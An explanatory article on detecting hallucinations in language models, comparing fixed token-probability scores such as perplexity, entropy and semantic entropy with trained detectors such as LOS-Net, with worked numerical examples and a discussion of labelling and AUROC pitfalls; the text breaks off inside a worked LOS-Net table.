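# Trained detectors and fixed token-probability scores for finding hallucinations in language models

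## What does a hallucination detector look at, and how is its accuracy measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It can write false statements as fluently as true ones, and researchers call false or unfounded output a hallucination. A hallucination detector is a second program, usually far smaller, that scores a finished answer. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be a hallucination. The system's operator picks a threshold and either withholds answers that score above it or sends them to a person to check.

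Many detectors work from probabilities that the language model already computes as it writes. A fixed score combines those probabilities into one number using a hand-written rule, such as taking their average. A trained detector is a small classifier fit on answers already labelled correct or hallucinated. Whether the labelling is worthwhile depends a good deal on how one defines a hallucination and measures the detector's accuracy.

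### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

A survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the output contradicts or invents facts, and failures of faithfulness, where it departs from the prompt, the supplied context or its own logic. Most studies of probability-based detectors use a coarser definition and count any wrong answer as a hallucination. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) treats errors of every kind as hallucinations, and Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, adopt its set-up for their trained detector, LOS-Net. They ask the model a question, compare its reply with the known answer, and call a mismatch a hallucination. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*,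 also include bad reasoning. In one of their examples, a model counts a carrot as a fruit and then adds up the total wrongly.

Other studies ask whether a supplied document supports the answer. The setting is usually retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and the model answers from them. For the corpus that Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *RAGTruth*, annotators marked every passage that conflicts with the source or has no basis in it. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards, and the business record it received does not mention cards, that is a hallucination even if the restaurant does take them. (The annotators gave such cases an extra tag, so that others can leave them out.)

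The same sentence would not count as a hallucination under the wrong-answer definition. So a model can be confident and correct and still have its output labeled a hallucination on RAGTruth, and a detector that looks for signs of missing knowledge is unlikely to catch it. A score on one kind of benchmark is therefore weak evidence of performance on the other. Researchers also use different terms. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) calls output that contradicts the context intrinsic and output that the context cannot verify extrinsic, while other researchers group both under faithfulness.

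### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose someone asks in which year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model replies "In 1887". The right answer is 1889. With invented numbers, the three steps might look like this:

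| Step | Chosen token | Probability | Log-probability | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In | 0.90 | −0.11 | It 0.05, The 0.02 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.96 | −0.04 | May 0.02, 19 0.01 |
| 3 | 87 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 89 0.35, 88 0.10 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is 0 when a token is certain and grows more negative as the token becomes less likely. Programmers prefer it because adding is easier on a computer than multiplying many small numbers. Here, the three log-probabilities sum to about −1.06, which corresponds to 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.40, or a 35% chance of this exact answer.

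The third column holds the chosen-token probabilities, which are all that most fixed scores use. The distribution sequence holds the complete next-token distribution at each step, so it also includes the tokens that the model did not choose. These matter here because the correct "89" was only slightly less probable than the token that the model picked. Bar-Shalom and colleagues give a clearer example, in which the chosen token has probability 0.5 and the other 0.5 may belong to a single token or be spread over many. The chosen-token probability is the same in both cases, but the kind of uncertainty is different. Since a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, detectors normally keep only the K most probable candidates at each step, called the top-K.

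These numbers come from a model writing its own answer. A technique called teacher forcing gets them for existing text by feeding the text to the model and recording the probability the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. If a person had written "In 1889", teacher forcing with the model above would return 0.90, 0.96 and 0.35.

For their main benchmark, Shapiro and colleagues take labelled answers from several older datasets, written by many different writers, and run them all through a single model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, to get comparable probabilities. A low probability then means that Llama would have been unlikely to write that token, not that the original writer was uncertain. The difference may be modest, since only about 2% of the tokens in these answers fell outside Llama's 19 most likely alternatives. They also test their detector on answers that Llama wrote, but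 only on a handful of datasets, because generating new answers for the whole benchmark would require new labels.

### Three levels of access

What a detector can use depends on what the owner of the language model reveals.

- **Black-box access** gives the text alone. A detector can still ask the model how confident it is, or request several answers to the same question and measure how far they disagree.
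- **Grey-box access** adds the output probabilities. Commercial interfaces often return only the top few candidates, and Shapiro and colleagues settle on K = 20 partly because it matches the limit of most of them. In the twelve models they checked, the top 20 held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability.
- **White-box access** opens up the internal states, the long lists of numbers that the model computes on the way to each token. A trained detector that reads them is a hidden-state probe. It needs a model that one can run oneself.

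In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors over 17 datasets under one protocol and found that average accuracy was nearly the same at each level of access to the model. On Llama 3.2 3B, black-box methods averaged 66.1, grey-box methods 66.5 and white-box methods 65.9, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The white-box methods on that model ranged from 56.7 to 75.5, and the best of them scored higher than every other method. The comparison between grey-box and white-box methods doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of access, because all the grey-box methods in this benchmark work without training, while nearly all the white-box ones have some fitted part.

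### Where the labels come from

A classifier is a function with adjustable weights. During training, a program gives it labelled examples one at a time, compares its output with the label (for example, 1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The classifiers here are tiny compared with language models. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) uses a two-layer network on top of internal states, while LOS-Net has about a million weights and HALT about five million. They still need many labelled examples. Bar-Shalom and colleagues train on 10,000 labelled answers per dataset, and HALT's training set has roughly 60,000.

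The easiest way to label an answer is to match it against a reference. Du and colleagues call an answer truthful if BLEURT, a learned similarity measure, scores it above 0.5. Many other studies use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and count anything below 0.3 as hallucinated. Matching can easily mislabel answers. If the reference is "1889" and the reply is "It opened to the public in the spring of 1889", only one of the reply's ten words matches. The extra words lower the ROUGE-L score to 0.18, so the correct answer is labelled as hallucinated.

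In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three annotators judged 200 answers from the model Mistral 7B. They found that only 40% of the answers labelled hallucinated by ROUGE matching were wrong, compared with 74% of those labelled hallucinated by a second language model acting as judge. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers. The choice of sample is less likely to explain why the second model's labels matched the annotators' judgments more often than ROUGE's did.

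Human annotation is the standard for the other methods, but annotators sometimes disagree. For RAGTruth, two annotators read each of nearly 18,000 responses, and responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on the response as a whole, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were hallucinated.

Using a language model as the judge falls between the two in cost. Li and colleagues give GPT-4o-mini the question, the acceptable answers and any known wrong ones. It labels each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and they then drop the abstentions. *The Illusion of Progress* uses the same judge model but counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination. This difference could noticeably change the results for a language model that often declines to answer.

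### AUROC and macro-F1, by hand

Suppose a detector scores six answers, three of them hallucinated.

| Answer | Detector's score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | hallucinated |
| B | 0.7 | correct |
| C | 0.6 | hallucinated |
| D | 0.4 | hallucinated |
| E | 0.3 | correct |
| F | 0.1 | correct |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random correct one. In the example, the three hallucinated answers (A, C and D) and three correct ones (B, E and F) form nine pairs. A outscores all three correct answers, while C and D each outscore E and F but score lower than B. The hallucinated answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.78. A tie would count as half a win. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating AUROC doesn't require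 a threshold, which is convenient for researchers, but the result doesn't show which threshold to use when deploying a detector.

Precision is the fraction of the answers a detector puts in a class that belong there, and recall is the fraction of the answers belonging to that class that the detector puts there. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall at one chosen threshold. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for correct ones.

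With a threshold of 0.5, the detector above flags A, B and C, and its macro-F1 is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.35, it also catches D, which raises its macro-F1 to 0.83 but does not change its AUROC.

Neither figure is easy to compare between datasets with different hallucination rates, which vary widely. In RAGTruth, 29% of the question-answering responses contain a hallucination, compared with 69% of the responses that turn structured data into prose. Macro-F1 depends directly on this rate. A detector that flags every answer has no skill, but it scores 0.33 when half the answers are hallucinated and 0.44 when 80% are. Five of the methods that Shapiro and colleagues tested scored exactly 0.445 on a group of questions where 80% of the answers were hallucinated, because they gave practically every answer the same verdict.

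The hallucination rate alone does not change AUROC, but pooling tasks with different rates can. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B, where the hallucination rates on the three tasks are 86%, 52% and 46%. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and checks nothing else gets an AUROC of 0.71 on the pooled set. ReDeEP, a published detector that uses the model's internal states, gets 0.73 on the pooled set but 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 on the individual tasks, so most of its pooled score probably reflects which task an answer came from.

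Even a properly measured AUROC doesn't show what share of a detector's flags will be correct in use, because that also depends on how many answers are wrong. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 500, and 400 of those flags are correct. If only 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, it flags 230, and only 40 of those flags are correct.

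Faulty labels also distort a detector's measured accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* tests perplexity, a fixed score based on the average token log-probability, on Mistral 7B's answers to real search queries. It reports an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE labels and 0.58 with labels from a model acting as judge. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same questions, the AUROC barely changes, from 0.71 to 0.70. Because the difference varies so much between models, subtracting a fixed amount would not correct older results based on ROUGE.

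### Familiar data, new data, and a little retraining

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same dataset and the same language model as the training data. Li and colleagues, for instance, use 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation (choosing settings) and 20% for testing. In-distribution tests are the easiest for a trained detector, because any pattern in the dataset that correlates with the label will help it, even if the pattern is unrelated to error. For that reason, Dubanowska and colleagues recommend training on one dataset and testing on another. They would apply the same rule to untrained methods whose settings were tuned on data.

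In zero-shot transfer, researchers apply the detector unchanged to a new dataset or a new language model. Shapiro and colleagues train on four groups of tasks and test on those plus six more. They don't call the result zero-shot because they used validation examples from all ten groups to choose the final version of the detector and its threshold, which is still a form of exposure to the new tasks, though weaker than training on them.

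Fine-tuned transfer allows brief further training on labels from the new setting. Bar-Shalom and colleagues give LOS-Net 10 passes over the new training data, which takes less than a minute, compared with 300 or more passes in a normal run. This kind of transfer still needs labels, and obtaining them is the main burden. Because 10 passes might be enough to train a decent detector from scratch, they also train a fresh LOS-Net for the same 10 passes on the same labels. They credit the earlier training only where the transferred detector does better than the fresh one.

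## How do fixed scores turn token probabilities into a verdict?

A fixed score has no weights to train, so an operator can apply it immediately to a new dataset or language model. One can calculate the simplest scores by hand.

### Six scores for two answers

Suppose a user asks a language model to name the second person to walk on the Moon, and it replies "The second person on the Moon was Collins". The answer is wrong because Michael Collins stayed in orbit while Buzz Aldrin followed Neil Armstrong onto the surface. The user also asks who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the model correctly replies "That novel is the work of Mary Shelley". The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

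| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The | second | person | on | the | Moon | was | Collins |
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Correct answer | That | novel | is | the | work | of | Mary | Shelley |
| Probability | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Only the name has a low probability in the wrong answer. The name has a high probability in the correct answer, but the words around it have lower ones because the sentence could have been phrased in several ways.

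Let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities of the N chosen tokens. Token entropy also uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not choose. At each step it is H = −Σ q ln q, where q is the probability of each token in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. To calculate it here, we assume that "Aldrin" had 0.35 and "Buzz" had 0.25 at the last step of the wrong answer, and that at every other step one other token had all the remaining probability.

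| Score | Formula | Wrong answer | Correct answer | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | (p₁ + … + p_N) / N | 0.89 | 0.79 | correct answer |
| Minimum probability | smallest p | 0.40 | 0.55 | wrong answer |
| Maximum probability | largest p | 0.99 | 0.99 | tie |
| Perplexity | exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N) | 1.16 | 1.29 | correct answer |
| Mean token entropy | (H₁ + … + H_N) / N | 0.26 | 0.41 | correct answer |
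| Maximum token entropy | largest H | 1.08 | 0.69 | wrong answer |

Low probability, high perplexity and high entropy are all signs of doubt. (A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at every step.) All three averages rank these answers in the wrong order, because high confidence on seven tokens outweighs the doubt about the name. The minimum probability and the maximum entropy rank them correctly because each uses only the least certain step. The maximum probability is of little use, since almost every sentence contains a nearly certain token.

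In real hallucinations, the first token is often the only one that entropy can flag. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, compared ordinary tokens with tokens from passages that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as hallucinated. Entropy distinguished the first token of a hallucinated passage from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models tested. For later tokens, the AUROC was barely above 0.5, probably because the first token makes the rest easy to predict. For example, once a model has written the wrong first name, a matching surname follows almost automatically. The median hallucinated passage was six to eight tokens long, so averaging over a passage mixes one informative token with several uninformative ones.

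The minimum can also mislead when an irrelevant word gets a low probability. If "That" had received 0.30 instead of 0.55, the minimum would have ranked the *Frankenstein* answer as the more suspicious one, even though "That" has no bearing on who wrote the book.

### What the chosen tokens leave out

Four of the six scores use only the chosen tokens' probabilities, so they are the same whether the remaining probability belongs to one strong rival or is spread over many weak ones. Entropy differs between the two cases. If the chosen token has probability 0.5, the entropy of that step is 0.69 when one rival has the other 0.5 and 2.65 when fifty rivals have 0.01 each.

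*Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the LOS-Net paper, describes a second ambiguity. A chosen token with probability 0.1 may be the most likely of many weak candidates, or another token may have been much more likely at that step. Entropy alone doesn't resolve this either, because it doesn't depend on which token was chosen. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever of them ends up in the answer. A detector that uses both the distribution and the chosen token can distinguish these cases. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also prove that their network can approximate the mean, minimum and maximum rules as special cases.

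Even the full probability distribution over next tokens doesn't show whether the competing tokens lead to different meanings. Fifty competing tokens could begin fifty different names or fifty wordings of the same statement.

### Weighting tokens by meaning

*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces TokenSAR, a score that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. The software deletes one token at a time and uses a sentence-similarity model to measure how much the meaning changes. It then scales these changes to add up to 1 and uses them as the weights w in the sum of w × (−ln p) over all tokens. With equal weights, the score would be the logarithm of the perplexity, which is 0.15 for the Collins answer and 0.25 for the Shelley answer. If the names carry half of the weight in each answer, the scores become 0.48 for Collins and 0.18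 for Shelley, so the wrong answer, Collins, now looks more suspicious.

Duan and colleagues examined the model OPT-13B's answers to CoQA, a set of conversational questions. Most tokens had little effect on an answer's meaning, yet together they accounted for more of the measured uncertainty than the relevant tokens did.

Claim-conditioned probability works on the rivals instead. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three things a model can be uncertain about: which claim to make next, how to word it, and what the facts are. Only the last bears on truth. Their software puts each of the ten most probable alternatives in place of the chosen word, and a small language model judges whether the new text entails the original, contradicts it or does neither. Alternatives that do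 neither are dropped, on the assumption that they begin a different claim. The score for the word is then

CCP = (probability of words with the same meaning) / (probability of words with the same or a contradictory meaning).

Common function words such as "the" automatically get a score of 1. The software scores a claim by multiplying the scores of the claim's words and subtracting the product from 1.

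For "Collins", the calculation gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25) = 0.40. If the model had written "Aldrin", the chosen-token probability would have been only 0.35, so the correct answer would have looked slightly more suspicious than the wrong one under the mean, the minimum and perplexity. But "Buzz" refers to the same man. If the entailment model treats the two names as equivalent, "Aldrin" scores (0.35 + 0.25) / 1.00 = 0.60, which is higher than the score for "Collins". Fadeeva and colleagues found that this extra step added about 8% to the time needed to generate and score 100 biographies, not counting the separate step of splitting each text into claims.

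### Asking the model again

Two methods take more computation because they run the language model again after it has answered. One of them, P(True), needs one more run (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*). The prompt contains the original question, the proposed answer, and a question about whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. It ends just before the choice, and the score is the probability the model gives to (A).

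On their own, these probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that they didn't match how often the answers were correct, and most were close to 50%. Adding 20 solved examples to the prompt improved calibration, but did less for AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably with short answers, but less with computer programs and worked maths solutions. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are harder for it to judge than answers from elsewhere because it tends to produce answers it already rates as plausible.

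Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. In Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. A second language model compares the answers and groups together those that entail each other in both directions, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
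3. The software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculates the entropy −Σ P ln P over the groups.

A simpler version replaces the probabilities with the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well. If four of ten answers to the Moon question name Collins and six name Aldrin, in various wordings, the semantic entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6) = 0.67. If all ten answers to the *Frankenstein* question name Mary Shelley, it is 0, even if no two are worded alike. Counting those ten different wordings as separate answers would give an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples.

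Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). But the method can group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. Semantic entropy is also a score for the question more than for any one reply, so a user who received "Aldrin" would see the same warning as one who received "Collins".

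Long texts need further steps because two biographies of the same person can differ just by including different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then generated new answers to those questions and measured how much the answers varied. This multiplies the number of model runs, so doing it for every reply would take a lot of computation.

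### Confident errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. They say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data repeated a common misconception. Fadeeva and colleagues give the same warning about claim-conditioned probability, and add that their score is of limited use for events after the model's training data ends.

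If the training data had often named Collins as the second man on the Moon, the model might give his name a probability of 0.97. All ten samples would name Collins, and the semantic entropy would be 0. The other scores would make the answer look just as reliable. A threshold strict enough to flag this answer would also flag most correct ones. P(True) is based on a different question, whether the proposed answer is true, but the same error would probably affect the model's reply to that question too.

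Kadavath and colleagues turned many multiple-choice tasks into true-or-false questions and found that their largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. It is hard to say how many hallucinations are confident errors. Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer in their tests, including those the model gave consistently, and they take the success of semantic entropy as a sign that arbitrary errors make up a large share of the total. But an AUROC of 0.79 means that about one pair in five was ranked wrongly, and we can't tell from this figure how many of those failures came from confident errors and how many from noise in the score.

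### Longer answers look less certain

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with every token whose probability is below 1. Five tokens at 0.80 each give 0.33, while fifty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.08, even though each token in the longer answer is more probable. Perplexity and the mean adjust for length by dividing by the number of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues also normalise for length, but they note that the practice has little theoretical justification. Length also affects the minimum, because a longer answer has more chances to include an unlikely token. If each token has an independent 2% chance of falling below the threshold, the minimum flags about 10% of five-token answers and 64% of fifty-token answers.

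Some scores rate long answers as uncertain, which becomes a serious problem when the correctness labels also depend on length. ROUGE-L, a measure of text overlap, tends to mark long answers as wrong even when they are correct, so these scores agree with its labels for a reason unrelated to truth. *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics* (Santilli, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) traced a conflict between two earlier studies to this effect. One study had labelled answers by text overlap and the other with a judge model, and the overlap labels had made sequence probability look better than it was.

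*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, tested eight uncertainty scores on four datasets and four models, using seven ways of labelling the answers. It included baselines that only counted the tokens or characters in an answer. These baselines were competitive with real uncertainty scores when the labels were based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when the labels came from judge models. The result with judge models is more believable, because their labels best matched those of four annotators who each checked the same 450 answers.

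The same paper proves that labelling mistakes unrelated to a score pull its AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically favouring any method. This kind of error, which is related to the score, can push its AUROC in either direction and change which method ranks first. Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models for labelling, but warn that using the same model as both judge and part of the detector could create a new shared bias. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* suggests averaging over several judges.

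### Do fixed scores really need no data?

Calculating a fixed score doesn't require labelled answers, but turning it into a verdict usually does. Kang and colleagues note that an uncertainty score becomes a hallucination detector only when someone sets a threshold. Fadeeva and colleagues chose their threshold using a validation set.

Setting a threshold doesn't require labels. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied hallucinations in German-to-English translation and flagged roughly the worst-scoring 0.4% of 1.3 million sentences. They chose this share because earlier work had put the hallucination rate between 0.2% and 2%, and they expected theirs to be near the low end. The method needs many outputs and a reasonable guess at the error rate. The error rate is much harder to guess for a chatbot that answers all kinds of questions.

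Someone also has to choose the statistic, and the formulas alone don't show which will work best. Guerreiro and colleagues learned from 3,415 translations annotated by professional translators that the average log-probability was the best detector they tested. Fadeeva and colleagues used the maximum token entropy as a baseline because it clearly beat the average in preliminary experiments. The Collins example would also favour using the single worst token. Yet when Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the mean and minimum probabilities on three datasets and two models, the mean did better in all six cases. When they used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, the mean did better in three cases and the minimum in two, with one tie.

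The methods that need more computation involve similar choices. Farquhar and colleagues used a separate analysis to choose the number of samples, ten, and checked their entailment model against human raters. Their version of P(True) included up to 20 labelled examples in the prompt.

Changing the language model can also make an old threshold unsuitable. Kadavath and colleagues found that models' probabilities were badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its probability, largely fixed this on three sets of tasks. Without such a correction, an operator who kept the old threshold could flag far too few answers.

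Still, picking one statistic and one threshold takes far fewer labels than fitting a million weights. If a threshold catches 80 of 100 labelled hallucinations, the true catch rate is probably between about 72% and 88%, which is precise enough for many uses. Collecting 100 hallucinations also takes much less work than collecting the 10,000 labelled answers per dataset that LOS-Net trains on.

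## How does a trained detector read the whole distribution sequence?

In the simplest trained detectors, a person picks a few summary statistics and training only sets their weights. LOS-Net instead takes in the token distribution at every step, and training determines which of its features affect the score.

### Four statistics and a small classifier

Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, reduce each answer to four numbers:

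- the minimum probability of any chosen token
- the mean probability of the chosen tokens
- the largest gap, at any step, between the probability of the top candidate and that of the chosen token
- the smallest spread, at any step, between the most and the least probable token in the vocabulary

The least probable token in a large vocabulary has a probability close to 0, so the fourth number nearly equals the lowest probability of the top candidate at any position in the answer.

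For the wrong answer ending in "Collins" from the previous section, the four numbers are 0.40, 0.89, 0 and 0.40. For the correct answer ending in "Mary Shelley", they are 0.55, 0.79, 0 and 0.55. The third number, the gap, is 0 in both because every chosen token was also the top candidate. When a model always writes its top candidate, the gap is useless and the fourth number nearly repeats the first. But Quevedo and colleagues usually take the probabilities from a different model, the evaluator, by teacher forcing. The evaluator often gives another token the highest probability, and then all four numbers can differ.

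Two classifiers are trained on these four numbers. The first is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total x through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) to get a value between 0 and 1. Suppose training gave the minimum a weight of −10, the other three a weight of 0, and the constant a value of 4.75. The Collins answer would then score σ(0.75) = 0.68 and the Shelley answer σ(−0.75) = 0.32. The second classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units each, or about 266,000 weights. It can learn combinations that a logistic regression can't, for instance that a low minimum matters only when the mean is high.

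Quevedo and colleagues tested the network and the logistic regression on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. They trained on 2,000 answers per task and tested on the other 18,000, half of them hallucinated. With the best evaluator for each task, the network correctly classified 98% of summaries and 95% of answers to questions, but only 66% of dialogue replies. The logistic regression correctly classified 90% of summaries and 94% of answers to questions.

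The figure for summaries is hard to trust as a measure of hallucination detection. When Quevedo and colleagues hid the source document from the evaluator, accuracy did not fall, and with the model BART as evaluator it rose from 77% to 99%. Nobody can judge whether a summary is faithful without the document, so the classifier must have relied on some other difference between the two groups of texts. Quevedo and colleagues suspect it was a pattern left by how the benchmark's texts were generated.

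Results were weaker on two other benchmarks. True-False contains plain statements on topics such as cities and animals, with no question or source text. The four-number detector's accuracy ranged from 38% to 57% across seven evaluators and six topics, about the same as guessing, while a hidden-state probe scored between 69% and 92% on the same topics. HELM contains sentences that six language models wrote as continuations of Wikipedia articles. On five of the six models, the four-number detector came close to MIND, a detector that uses internal states, and it beat MIND on the sixth. This comparison slightly favours the four-number detector because it uses the best of seven evaluators for each model, chosen after seeing the test results.

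### A weight for every rank

Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, start from a fixed score called the entropy production rate. It is the mean token entropy from the previous section, measured in bits and calculated from only the top K candidates. The omitted candidates add little entropy. In 180,000 tokens written by Mistral Small, the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. If the software samples only from the top 50 tokens, a missing probability of 0.0001 can add at most about 0.002 bits.

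The learned version splits the entropy up by rank. Let p be the probability of the k-th most probable token at step j. Its contribution to the entropy is

s(k, j) = −p log₂ p.

For each rank, the software computes the average and the maximum of s over all steps. The detector's score is a constant plus a weighted sum of these averages and maxima. With K = 15, logistic regression has to fit 15 weights for the averages, 15 for the maxima and the constant, which makes 31 numbers. Moslonka and colleagues consider a few hundred to a few thousand labelled answers a realistic amount of training data. If all the averages had the same weight and the maxima had zero weight, the score would rank answers exactly as the entropy production rate does.

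The Moon and *Frankenstein* answers show how the split can help. When the model wrote "Collins", the three candidates had probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which contribute 0.53, 0.53 and 0.50 bits. These are the largest contributions at each rank in the Moon answer. In the *Frankenstein* answer, the largest are 0.47 bits at the first rank, 0.53 at the second and none at the third, because we assumed that every step had only one rival. The mean entropy ranked the two answers in the wrong order, but a detector that gave most of its weight to the third-rank maximum would rank them correctly.

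Moslonka and colleagues trained on answers to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and split the data so that no question appeared in both the training and test sets. A judge model labeled the answers, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 95.7% of 1,333 answers. The table gives AUROC on the test questions.

| Language model | Entropy production rate | Four statistics (Quevedo and colleagues) | Learned version |
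|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.746 | 0.787 | 0.820 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.754 | 0.790 | 0.841 |
| Phi-4 | 0.782 | 0.838 | 0.854 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.814 | 0.861 | 0.858 |

Training raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09 over the untrained version. Some of that gain may come from the maxima rather than the learned weights, since the untrained version uses only an average. A fixed score based on the maximum entropy would have made the comparison more informative. On Falcon 3, adding candidates beyond the top eight to ten helped little.

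The detector's weights also apply to single steps, so it can highlight doubtful tokens as the model generates them. Moslonka and colleagues found that it sometimes flags uncertainty about wording instead of facts, especially near the beginning of an answer. This is hard to correct because the detector's features don't include a token's position. The classifiers of Quevedo and colleagues don't use position either, so shuffling the steps of an answer would leave both methods' scores unchanged.

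### What goes into LOS-Net

LOS-Net keeps one row of numbers for every step of the answer, in order. Its starting point is the distribution sequence, a table X with N rows, one per step, and V columns, one per token in the vocabulary. The software first sorts each row from highest to lowest and then keeps the first K values, 1,000 by default:

X′ = the first K columns of X after sorting each row.

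Bar-Shalom and colleagues give three reasons for this step. First, the full table can be enormous; one model they cite has a vocabulary of a million tokens. Second, vocabularies differ between language models, so a detector that expected a fixed list of tokens from one model would not work with another. Third, many commercial interfaces return only the top few candidates.

Sorting discards the identity of the tokens, as the paper acknowledges. A column that stood for a particular token, such as "Aldrin", now stands for a rank, such as "second most probable", and the detector can't tell which token held that rank. Other designs keep the identity of the tokens, or use a recurrent network to read the steps one after another.

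The sorted table also doesn't show which candidate the model actually chose. LOS-Net therefore takes two more numbers per step, the probability of the chosen token, pᵢ, and its rank:

rᵢ = the number of tokens v in the vocabulary for which X(i, v) > pᵢ.

The rank is 0 if the chosen token was the most probable one, 1 if one token was more probable, and so on. The software rescales the ranks to lie between −1 and 1 and combines them with the probabilities in a rank encoding:

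REᵢ = pᵢ · r̃ᵢ · w₁ + pᵢ · w₂.

Here r̃ᵢ is the rescaled rank, and w₁ and w₂ are lists of learned weights. Multiplying the rank by pᵢ keeps the encoding on a scale similar to that of the other inputs, which matters most when those inputs are log-probabilities or logits.

### A three-token answer

The reply "In 1887" to the question about the Eiffel Tower has three tokens. To keep the numbers small, suppose K is 3 and the vocabulary has only five tokens, so ranks 0 to 4 become −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose also that w₁ is (1, 0) and w₂ is (0, 1), so the encoding is the pair (pᵢ · r̃ᵢ, pᵢ).

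| Step | Sorted top three | Chosen token | p | Rank | Rescaled rank | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.02 | In | 0.90 | 0 | −1 | (−0.90, 0.90) |
| 2 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 | 18 | 0.96 | 0 | −1 | (−0.96, 0.96) |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 | 87 | 0.40 | 0 | −1 | (−0.40, 0.40) |

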